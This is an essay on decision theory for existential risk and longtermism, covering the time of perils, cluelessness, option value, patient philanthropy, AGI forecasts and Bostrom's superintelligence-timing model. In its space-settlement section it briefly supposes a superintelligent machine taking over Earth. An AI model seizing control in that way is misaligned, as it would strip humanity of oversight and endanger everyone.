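The article's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but its own formula and table give 16. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

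### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, thought that technology had made humanity powerful before it was wise. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad doubts that these would be enough. Several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those governments does now. But a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is 200-fold. The comparison is rough, since twenty times the concern could reduce risk by more or less than twentyfold, but it shows why Ord needs to describe how virtue would bring safety.

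Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they devote more of their labour and research to safety. Risk may then rise for a while and fall towards zero, as some economists think pollution does. But in Aschenbrenner's model, consumption causes the risk, whereas most pessimists worry about AI and engineered diseases, which come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although every country would rather let others pay.

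Settling space could protect humanity by putting people where one disaster can't reach them all. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 10 million. But settlements on neighbouring planets would not be independent in this way. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but he expects them to take many millennia, and the table shows that cutting risk gains little when the danger lasts even twenty centuries. Colonies on nearby planets would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall.

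Many people who expect a time of perils rely on the argument that advanced AI could end it. Thorstad left this argument out because it raised too many questions for one article, but Matthew Rendall takes it up in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He distinguishes a danger that recurs every year, such as nuclear war, from a transition that humanity has to get through once. Superintelligent AI might be such a transition, or it might prove impossible to build, in which case it was never a threat. If people built one that was both benign and dominant, it could suppress the other threats. Rendall gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't said 0.5% or 50%, he replied that the estimate was a subjective judgement, but he felt fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

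Someone unsure of the yearly risk of extinction should also expect humanity to last longer than a single middling estimate would suggest. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1% per year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate at least ten times too high. At a tenth of it, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should therefore put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

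This affects the value of removing a one-off danger. Suppose an effort would remove a threat that has a 1% chance of causing extinction this century and will never return. If all other dangers add up to a constant risk of 20% per century, removing the threat gives a gain of 0.04*v*. If they add up to 0.1%, the gain is about 10*v*. A person who thinks the two equally likely should expect a gain of about 5*v*, the average of the two gains. A constant risk of 10%, which is roughly the average of the two risks, would give a gain of only 0.09*v*.

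### The small-credence reply

In a passage that Thorstad (2025) quotes in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. On this view, the case for reducing risk remains largely intact even if the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, as Thorstad found in his article. To defeat that case, a critic has to show that the time of perils hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

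The arithmetic supports Chappell. Suppose a person is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century for ever, and sees a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after this one. If it does fall, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.02 × 1,000,000*v*, or 20,000*v*. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 200*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk were certain to stay constant.

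Thorstad replies that nobody has justified giving the time of perils a 1% probability. Anyone can name a future with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most such futures must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. The time of perils also requires risk to be very high now, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

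He adds that defenders of longtermism make this move repeatedly, asking for a small credence in a safe future, another in a huge population, and another in a decision theory that takes tiny chances seriously. In the example above, a second necessary claim with a 1% probability would reduce the 200*v* to 2*v*, and a third would reduce it to 0.02*v*, less than the effort would gain under constant risk. This multiplication is correct only if the claims are independent. For a person who ignores chances below some threshold, the combined probability may fall below it sooner than expected. An argument that people have a duty to help the far future works only if the gain is very large, so fewer of these reductions would be enough to defeat it.

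Chappell answered in the comments that he was correcting a mistake in reasoning, not offering his 1% as evidence. He also rejected the idea that his opponent's starting probabilities should stand until somebody refutes them. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that people generally want to avoid dying and may keep working towards safety for as long as they exist, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This is a good reason to treat the two stories differently.

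In the worked example, the chance of a safe future adds less than 0.1*v* only if its probability is below 1 in 200,000. Thorstad's objections to wisdom, wealth and space settlement as routes to safety don't support a probability that low for all routes combined, especially as his article set aside the route through AI. But they do count against assuming 1% because it sounds modest. Someone who chooses work because of the chance of a safe future should be able to describe how the risk would fall, and should check whether their project still looks worthwhile if that is a hundred or a thousand times less likely than they think.

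The essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a separate doubt. Even if a wonderful future is fairly likely, preventing near-term extinction may do little to make it more likely. For example, an effort that prevents extinction in 2049 might only delay it until 2050. The essay assumes that most of the probability taken from early extinction goes to futures only slightly better, and that the amount going to better futures falls exponentially with their value.

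Whether this is right depends on the threat. Deflecting an asteroid changes nothing else about the world, so humanity regains whatever chance of a great future it would have had without the asteroid. Persuading two hostile governments to postpone a war may leave them just as likely to fight it the next year. The exponential fall is an assumption, with no evidence for it in the asteroid case. But for any project, it helps to ask whether it would remove a danger or only delay it.

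### The optimizer's curse

The calculations so far have assumed that the values are known. In practice, people compare rough guesses and choose the highest, which tends to be too high even when nobody is biased. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. Suppose three projects are each worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85. With a hundred such projects, the highest will average about 2.5. An analyst who chooses the project with the highest estimate and believes that estimate will usually be disappointed.

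The curse is worst for the projects people understand least. A well-measured project can't look much better than it is, but a speculative one can easily rank first because somebody guessed too high. Work on the long-run future relies on many such guesses, so a ranking by raw expected value will tend to put it first whether or not it belongs there.

Karnofsky proposed a correction in 2011, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, he argued that people should combine each estimate with what they already know about projects of that kind, and that the rougher the estimate, the less they should trust it. The standard way to do this, if both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, is to move from the usual value towards the estimate by the fraction

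(variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of the estimate's error)

Suppose projects of some kind typically save 10 lives per $100,000, with a standard deviation of 10. A careful trial suggests that project A saves 30, with a standard error of 5. The fraction of the gap between 30 and the typical 10 to keep is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26. A rough calculation suggests that project B saves 200, with a standard error of 100. The fraction to keep is then 100/(100 + 10,000), or about 0.01, so the corrected estimate is about 12. The correction takes project B's estimate from almost seven times project A's to less than half of it.

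If the error grows with the estimate, a larger claim can lead to a smaller corrected estimate. If someone claimed that project B would save 2,000 lives, with a standard error of 1,000, the corrected estimate would fall to about 10. Karnofsky used this reasoning to explain why nobody should pay Pascal's mugger.

The correction depends heavily on the bell curve, under which a project twenty times better than average is practically impossible before any evidence is considered. Suppose instead that projects commonly differ by factors of ten, and that the estimate for project B may also be off by a factor of ten either way. The corrected estimate is then about 45 lives, halfway between 10 and 200 on a logarithmic scale, and project B beats project A again. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to reduce speculative estimates, but the size of the reduction depends on how widely projects differ,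 and nobody has a record of past attempts to save the long-run future that would show this.

The same correction raises estimates that are too low. If a funder quickly estimates that a neglected cause saves 1 life per $100,000, with a standard error of 20, the formula raises the estimate to about 8. This matters for causes that funders dismiss as intractable on little evidence, since a hasty low estimate deserves as much suspicion as a hasty high one. A funder who applies Karnofsky's correction only to high estimates will be more cautious than his argument requires.

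For someone choosing what to work on, all of this is a reason to widen the error bars, adjust the estimates, and prefer a project with good evidence when the adjusted figures are close, but not a reason to stop. Karnofsky himself defended hits-based giving five years later.

### Cluelessness

Correcting an estimate for error assumes that the estimate is at least right about whether an action does more good than harm. *Cluelessness* (2016), by Hilary Greaves, examines cases where it may not be. Almost any action changes the distant future. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when their children are conceived, and therefore who those children are. One of their descendants could be a tyrant. But there is equally good reason to think that walking past would produce the tyrant, so Greaves argues that these possibilities cancel out and people can ignore them.

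She thinks other cases are harder. Distributing bednets saves children, but it may also affect population growth, the local economy and how much a government does for its citizens. There are specific arguments that these effects will be good in the long run, and others that they will be bad. These arguments don't match each other the way the two tyrants do, so there is no obvious reason for them to cancel and no obvious way to weigh them.

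Some philosophers respond that a person in this position should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose a project will save 100 lives soon and will eventually either save a million more or lead to a million deaths. For someone who puts the chance of the good outcome at exactly 50%, the expected long-run effects cancel out, leaving an expected gain of 100 lives. But if the evidence supports anything from 49% to 51%, the expected long-run effect lies between a loss of 20,000 lives and a gain of 20,000. The project is then better than doing nothing on some of these probabilities and worse on others.

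In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considered a plausible rule for choosing under a range of probabilities, which permits any option unless another has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Under this rule, someone who cares about the whole future may be free to give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, instead of to a bednet charity. Mogensen argued that effective altruists lack a convincing decision theory that takes the long run and its uncertainty seriously and still supports their rankings. He did not conclude that the two charities are equally good.

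In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni extends the problem to outcomes that nobody has thought of. Someone listing the coming century's dangers in 1900 could not have included computer viruses or nuclear winter, and today's lists presumably have similar gaps. An analyst can add a row for "everything else" but has little idea what value to put in it. DiGiovanni argues that this makes estimates of an action's total effect so imprecise that people often can't say whether the action does more good than harm.

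Preventing extinction has one very clear long-run effect, but *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that nobody can tell whether the long-run future will be good. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years out, and the view of some demographers that population forecasts should stop at around 30 years. Estimates of the future's value look ahead at least 100 million years. If people know nothing about whether life will be worth living then, good and bad futures are equally likely and the expected value of the far future is zero. The case for acting would then rest on saving the people the catastrophe would kill, and on that basis some global health charities do better than efforts to prevent extinction.

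But poor forecasts of events don't show that we are this ignorant. People who can't predict a single election in 2300 may still think that humanity will more often try to make its descendants happy than miserable. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, either all good or all equally bad, and the chance that they are good is 50.5%. The expected value is then equivalent to 10¹⁴ good lives, the restricted figure on which Greaves and MacAskill still found AI safety ahead of bednets. The argument works only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. Someone whose probabilities range from below 50% to above it would not get zero either, and would face Mogensen's problem again.

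Even if the expected value of the future were zero, there would be a reason to work on trajectory changes. If a good future and an equally bad one were equally likely, raising the chance of the good one from 50% to 51% would be worth 2% of the value of a good future, although preventing extinction would be worth nothing beyond the lives it saved at the time. But it is difficult to find an action that would have this effect for thousands of years, and the same forecasting record is a reason to doubt that anyone can.

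Doing nothing and changing jobs also have unknown long-run effects, so cluelessness isn't a reason to stop acting. If the argument succeeds, people can't claim that one choice is better for the world as a whole, and have to choose on other grounds.

### When the expected value is undefined

An expected value can also fail to exist. Decision theorists illustrate this with the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, the player wins 2. If it takes two, the player loses 2. Three tosses win 8/3, four lose 4, and so on, with gains and losses alternating and growing larger as they become less likely. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms approach a total of 0.69. Adding two gains for every loss gives a total that approaches 1.04, and other orders can give any total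 at all. Nothing in the definition of expected value favours one order over another, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined. He considers a time so distant that we have almost no evidence about it, and supposes that life has spread into clusters. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the clusters eventually become too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. Life as a whole might then last an extraordinarily long time, and it might be mostly happy or mostly miserable. Every possible total value is finite, but very large totals are likely enough that the good possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so the two have no defined sum.

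Even if we give this model only a small probability, expected values are still undefined, because a mixture that includes any chance of an undefined gamble is itself undefined. Expected value theory could not then rank any option above another. We could not even use it to conclude that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future were equally good, or that saving a child's life was better than leaving the child to die.

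One might object that growth can't go on forever, since the matter within reach is probably limited. If the total value of the future has a ceiling and a floor, its expected value exists. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows that unending growth is impossible, and that any probability of it above zero is enough to leave the expected value undefined. Chappell's argument also relies on a small credence, but there it raises the stakes instead of making the calculation impossible. Anyone who accepts this reasoning in one case needs a reason to reject it in the other.

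One response is to be sensitive to risk, for instance by counting a future according to the square root of its value, so that the most extreme outcomes no longer dominate. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory. He ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and takes the difference between the two options at each percentile. He then adds up these differences, leaving out equally small slices at the two ends, and finds the total they approach as the slices shrink. This gives sensible answers in his test cases, where identical cereals tie and saving the child is better.

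But the repaired theory implies that if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. If the future is more likely to be bad, the same increase is worse than any finite harm. Many people already find this kind of fanaticism hard to accept. It also makes the verdict depend entirely on whether the future is more likely to be good or bad, which people don't know if the argument from cluelessness is right. Another problem is that the repair allows the ranking of two options to change when each is mixed with the same third option, which most decision theorists regard as a flaw. Wilkinson concedes that more complicated models of the future might defeat the repair too.

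Someone deciding what to work on could conclude that the theory supports reducing extinction risk more strongly than ever, or that it no longer gives usable advice about the very distant future. The second conclusion seems safer while so much depends on a speculative model and on how one limits its extreme values. It also doesn't affect ordinary comparisons, such as which of two pandemic projects is more likely to work.

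### Work that doesn't need the whole future

Many people respond to these doubts by aiming at intermediate goals that look useful on many views of the future. A system that detects new diseases early would save lives in ordinary outbreaks and might prevent an extreme one, and people can justify building it without forecasting the distant future. Other such goals include keeping peace between the great powers and preserving institutions that can correct their own mistakes.

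Such goals are easier to check, but they don't fully avoid cluelessness. Research into dangerous diseases can leak, and an institution strong enough to prevent a catastrophe may be strong enough to support a dictator. People who accept DiGiovanni's argument will say that "robust" goals only seem robust because nobody has thought of the ways they could go wrong. In 2025, Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues suggested a different approach, called bracketing. Roughly, people set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the ones they can assess. This usually favours helping people in the near future, but it means ignoring most of the people the choice will affect.

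Thorstad allows that some work on catastrophic risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. An extinction this century would kill about 8 billion people. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for less, about $4,000. But if the risk is 5% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, AI safety costs only $250 a life, far less than bednets. Both estimates for AI safety rest on guesses about what the money would achieve, and like any others they need correcting for the optimizer's curse.

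When only present lives count, a grim outlook strengthens the case for acting. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth saves an expected 8 million of the people now alive, and cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves an expected 160 million. Neither figure depends on how long humanity will last or whether its distant future will be good.

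## Should one act now or wait to learn more?

To call a threat urgent is to claim that acting now would do more good than taking the same action later. This can be false even if the threat is real and worth reducing. Waiting may bring better information, cheaper methods or more money, but the damage may become permanent in the meantime.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to measure the value of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in its natural state, but everyone will know by the second period. Development is permanent, so the owner has a choice in the second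 period only if they preserve the land in the first.

If A and B are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, the value of waiting is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect from learning the facts and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect from choosing today, on the averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner with more information can always ignore it. Economists call it quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if the ignorance will never lift.

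In this model, waiting protects the land, but many other threats continue to do harm while people study them. Suppose a country uses a chemical that has a 30% chance of being harmful, and ten years of research would show whether it is. A ban costs $40 billion whenever the country imposes it, and the country can't get the money back if the chemical proves safe. If the chemical is harmful, it will do $160 billion of damage in the first decade and, without a ban, another $160 billion in the second. The country may be able to undo some of the first decade's damage at no cost.

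If the only options were to ban the chemical now or never, the country should ban it now, because the expected damage from the second decade alone would be 0.3 × 160, or $48 billion, which exceeds the ban's $40 billion cost. But a country that waits will pay for a ban only if the chemical turns out to be harmful, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 40, or $12 billion. The research therefore saves an expected $28 billion. The country must weigh that saving against the expected damage from the first decade that it can't undo.

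| Share of first-decade damage that is permanent | Expected cost of banning now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 billion | $12 billion | Wait |
| 25% | $40 billion | $24 billion | Wait |
| 50% | $40 billion | $36 billion | Wait |
| 75% | $40 billion | $48 billion | Ban now |
| 100% | $40 billion | $60 billion | Ban now |

Banning now becomes the better choice when about 58% of the damage is permanent. This threshold also depends on how much of the ban's cost is permanent. If the country could recover half its money after finding the chemical safe, banning now would have an expected cost of only $26 billion, and the threshold would fall to 29%. If the research produced no new information, waiting would never be better, because the country would face the same decision ten years later with the damage already done.

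Waiting to act on an existential threat is dangerous only if the catastrophe could happen during the wait, or if people could lose their chance to prevent it. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, but that alone doesn't put it in the bottom row. Astronomers who find an asteroid due in 300 years can spend a decade working out how best to deflect it.

### What climate economists found

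Climate policy involves both kinds of permanence. A power station can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, and greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere stay there for many years. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it favours action too much by leaving out the unrecoverable spending and too little by leaving out the lasting gases.

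In most of the models Pindyck reviewed, the first effect was larger. In one by Charles Kolstad, only the permanence of the investment mattered, because temperatures rose so slowly that people could always make slightly deeper emissions cuts later. Pindyck's own models also favoured waiting. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), a government should adopt a policy only if its benefits are at least γ/(γ − 1) times its costs, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the future becomes more uncertain. If γ is 2, the benefits must be at least twice the costs.

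None of these models included a catastrophe. Harry Clarke and William Reed studied a catastrophe that would reduce everyone's welfare to zero for ever. If its yearly probability is the same however much people pollute, they should pollute more, since they may as well consume while they can. If the probability rises steeply enough with pollution, they should pollute less and start cutting back sooner. So the possibility of a catastrophe is a reason to act sooner only if delay makes the catastrophe more likely.

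The value of waiting can also be small compared with the effect of ordinary mistakes. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which including the value of waiting justified more conservation, but made much less difference than correctly valuing the forest's global benefits.

### Investing to give later

A donor who waits can earn interest while learning more. The economist Philip Trammell makes this case for what he calls patient philanthropy in an interview, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more good* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century, and whoever spends it then will probably know more about what works.

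Other donors' impatience strengthens the argument for waiting. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models several funders who pay for the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. If most donors want results soon, a patient donor who also gives now mostly adds to causes that already have money, while later needs remain underfunded.

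However, the fund has to survive. A government may seize it, its trustees may stop caring about its purpose, or the catastrophe it was meant to prevent may happen first. If the chance of one of these is 2% a year, the fund's expected value after a century falls from $130 million to about $17 million. At 5% a year it is about $780,000, less than the donor started with, and at 10% it is about $3,500. With a 5% return, waiting is therefore no longer worthwhile once the yearly risk passes about 4.8%, unless doing good becomes cheaper in the meantime.

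Donors don't know how the cost of reducing existential risk will change over time. The essay *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding to predict it. For poverty, donors can at least look at how the cost of helping someone has changed as countries got richer.

The answer depends partly on whether people today have unusual influence over the long-run future. William MacAskill doubted that they do in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). If humanity lasts for a million centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million before considering any evidence, so we would need extraordinary evidence to conclude that it is. He also argued that influence depends on knowledge, which has been growing. Someone in 1700 who wanted to prevent plagues did not know what caused them, and we may be just as ignorant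 of something that people in 2300 will find obvious.

Toby Ord and others replied that we should not spread the probability evenly over all centuries. Extinction and permanent dictatorship can each happen only once, so earlier generations get the first chance to cause or prevent them. We also have evidence that our time is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, and the economy can't keep growing at its present rate for many thousands of years.

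MacAskill's million centuries matter less to a donor than they seem to, because a fund saved for later giving may not reach most of them. A donor who gives now needs to believe only that this century is more influential than any period the fund could reach, after allowing for interest and the risk of losing the money. Someone who expects the great danger to come this century can therefore give now and still accept that a few later centuries may matter more.

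### Slow projects and short forecasts

Forecasts for advanced AI have weakened the case for patience. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the same month, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

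A fund that opens in 2100 can't help with a danger that arrives in 2028. Even a 5% yearly chance that AI will make the fund useless would cancel the interest it earns, and these forecasts are far above that. MacAskill himself has moved towards acting sooner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could soon compress a century of technological change into a decade, and that some preparations have to start before that happens. A donor may still have reason to hold some money back for a year or two to see which safety methods work on the newest systems.

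Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also count against projects that take decades. The August 2026 post *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* defends one such project, reprogenetics, which uses genetic technology to let parents choose or change the genes their children inherit. The hope is that some of these children would be clever enough to solve AI alignment or find another way to avoid disaster. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* objected that a child born today won't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The FAQ concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless".

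The post's main reply is a calculation. Suppose humanity will become safe from AI in 50 years, and work on reprogenetics could bring this forward to 40. The work would then prevent extinction if AGI arrived between years 40 and 50. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already, the chance that it arrives in that period is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. At 10% a year, which the post calls extremely aggressive, the chance is still about 1%.

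The forecasts of late 2026 are more aggressive than either. But the result depends more on how the rest of the probability is spread out than on how soon AGI is likely to come.

| Forecast | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Risk removed by becoming safe 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each year | 23% | 13% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% each year | 41% | 1.5% | 1 point |
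| 20% each year | 67% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| 80% within 5 years, then 5% each year | 80% | 3.3% | 1.3 points |

The last forecast in the table gives the highest probability that AGI will come soon, but someone who holds it has over a hundred times as much reason to support slow work as someone who holds the third. This is because the last forecast also allows for current methods stalling, in which case AGI might take decades. Anyone who rejects slow projects because "AGI is coming soon" should therefore say what they expect if it doesn't.

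These figures favor reprogenetics because they are based on the assumptions that the project certainly makes humanity safe and that AGI before then certainly destroys it. If the project had only a 10% chance of working, the gain in the last row would be 0.13 points. Bringing the date forward by ten years would also take a whole field, and one more researcher would contribute a small part of that. Another commenter pointed out that reprogenetics has its own dangers, citing the history of eugenics.

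The post has two better arguments. First, a pause in AI development would need to be put to use. If governments agreed to stop for 30 years, slow projects could become the most valuable ones, and people who had refused to start them would have wasted part of the pause. Second, if every donor correctly ranks fast projects first, almost nobody will work on slow ones. The post illustrates this with a choice between being the 3,000th person working on AI safety and the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification. This is a reason to fund a few slow projects, even for somebody who thinks most of the money should go to fast ones.

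### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts these deaths as a harm of delaying superintelligence, which most work on AI risk does not do. Superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people alive now, who have 40 years left on average. In his model, if superintelligence goes well, they all get the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, they all die at once.

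If *x* is the chance that it goes badly, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *m*₀ today's yearly death rate, *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best delay is

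*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the wait costs about 2% of people their chance of a very long life. Gain and cost are nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

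| Best delay in the basic model | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 1% a year | None | None | None | 14 years |
| Risk falls 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk falls 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The best delay also depends on other assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years if people discount future years at 3%, but returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

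Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test that system. In that version of the model, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to fix a date in advance. This is Arrow and Fisher's value of waiting applied to AI.

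The model overstates the harm of delay because its death rate is too high. To get 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a short delay would not take away their chance to benefit. With 0.75% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years instead of eight months. Allowing for the death rate to rise as these people age would shorten the delay somewhat, but it would still be several years.

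Critics have mostly attacked the model's assumptions about value. Bostrom's 2003 case for accepting very long delays rested on the value of all the lives that might be lived later, and his new paper gives those lives no weight. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper also leaves out what living people want, since many care about future generations and hardly anyone would accept a 95% risk of dying in exchange for a chance to live for centuries. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

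An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a faint hope of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another defended the paper's focus on living people by citing a survey in which participants, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

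Who survives also makes no difference in the model. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can represent the fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that killed 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, so launching is the better choice under the basic model.

Bostrom replied to readers that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Häggström calls this a way of denying responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers may take literally. The paper establishes that delay causes losses, which people who ask for an indefinite ban ought to take into account. It can't be used to weigh those losses against the benefits of delay, because it leaves out nearly everything that made Bostrom's earlier work favour caution.

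### Precaution without probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and for new technologies people may have none that they trust. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for such cases in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Used everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since nobody could cross a road to see a friend. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

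- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- they care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept
- all the outcomes considered are realistic

Gardiner thought that climate change might meet these conditions. Unchecked warming could cause disasters whose odds nobody can estimate, while cutting emissions would leave people somewhat less rich than they might otherwise be.

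Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, makes the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every choice carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything, including doing nothing. A government that bans the pesticide DDT as a precaution may let malaria spread, and one that closes nuclear power stations may burn more coal.

Gardiner's conditions resolve much of this. If cutting emissions could realistically cause a disaster as bad as warming, the third condition would no longer separate the two options. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so if these were equally bad it would neither forbid nor recommend either option. This is better than a contradiction, but it provides no guidance in some of the hardest cases. For example, superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it an engineered disease might do so. Nor does everyone meet the second condition.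 A dying patient may care a great deal about the extra years that Bostrom describes, and little about the few months that caution guarantees. The fourth condition requires a rough judgement of probability, because people must decide which disasters are realistic.

Hans Jonas defended a stronger rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. When a technology could affect the existence of humanity, he wrote, people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one. He argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, so its mistakes do limited damage, while technology takes large steps and often gains a momentum that leaves no time to correct mistakes. In his view, people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity, because future people have not agreed to the bet and would lose everything if it failed.

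Jonas also distinguished between averting a great evil and pursuing a great improvement. He thought a leader may sometimes risk a nation to save it from destruction, but not to make it more glorious. This distinction gives him an answer to anyone who would risk extinction for wealth or longer lives. Bostrom would reply that death is itself the evil to avert. Jonas, who wrote the essay *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, did not see ordinary death that way.

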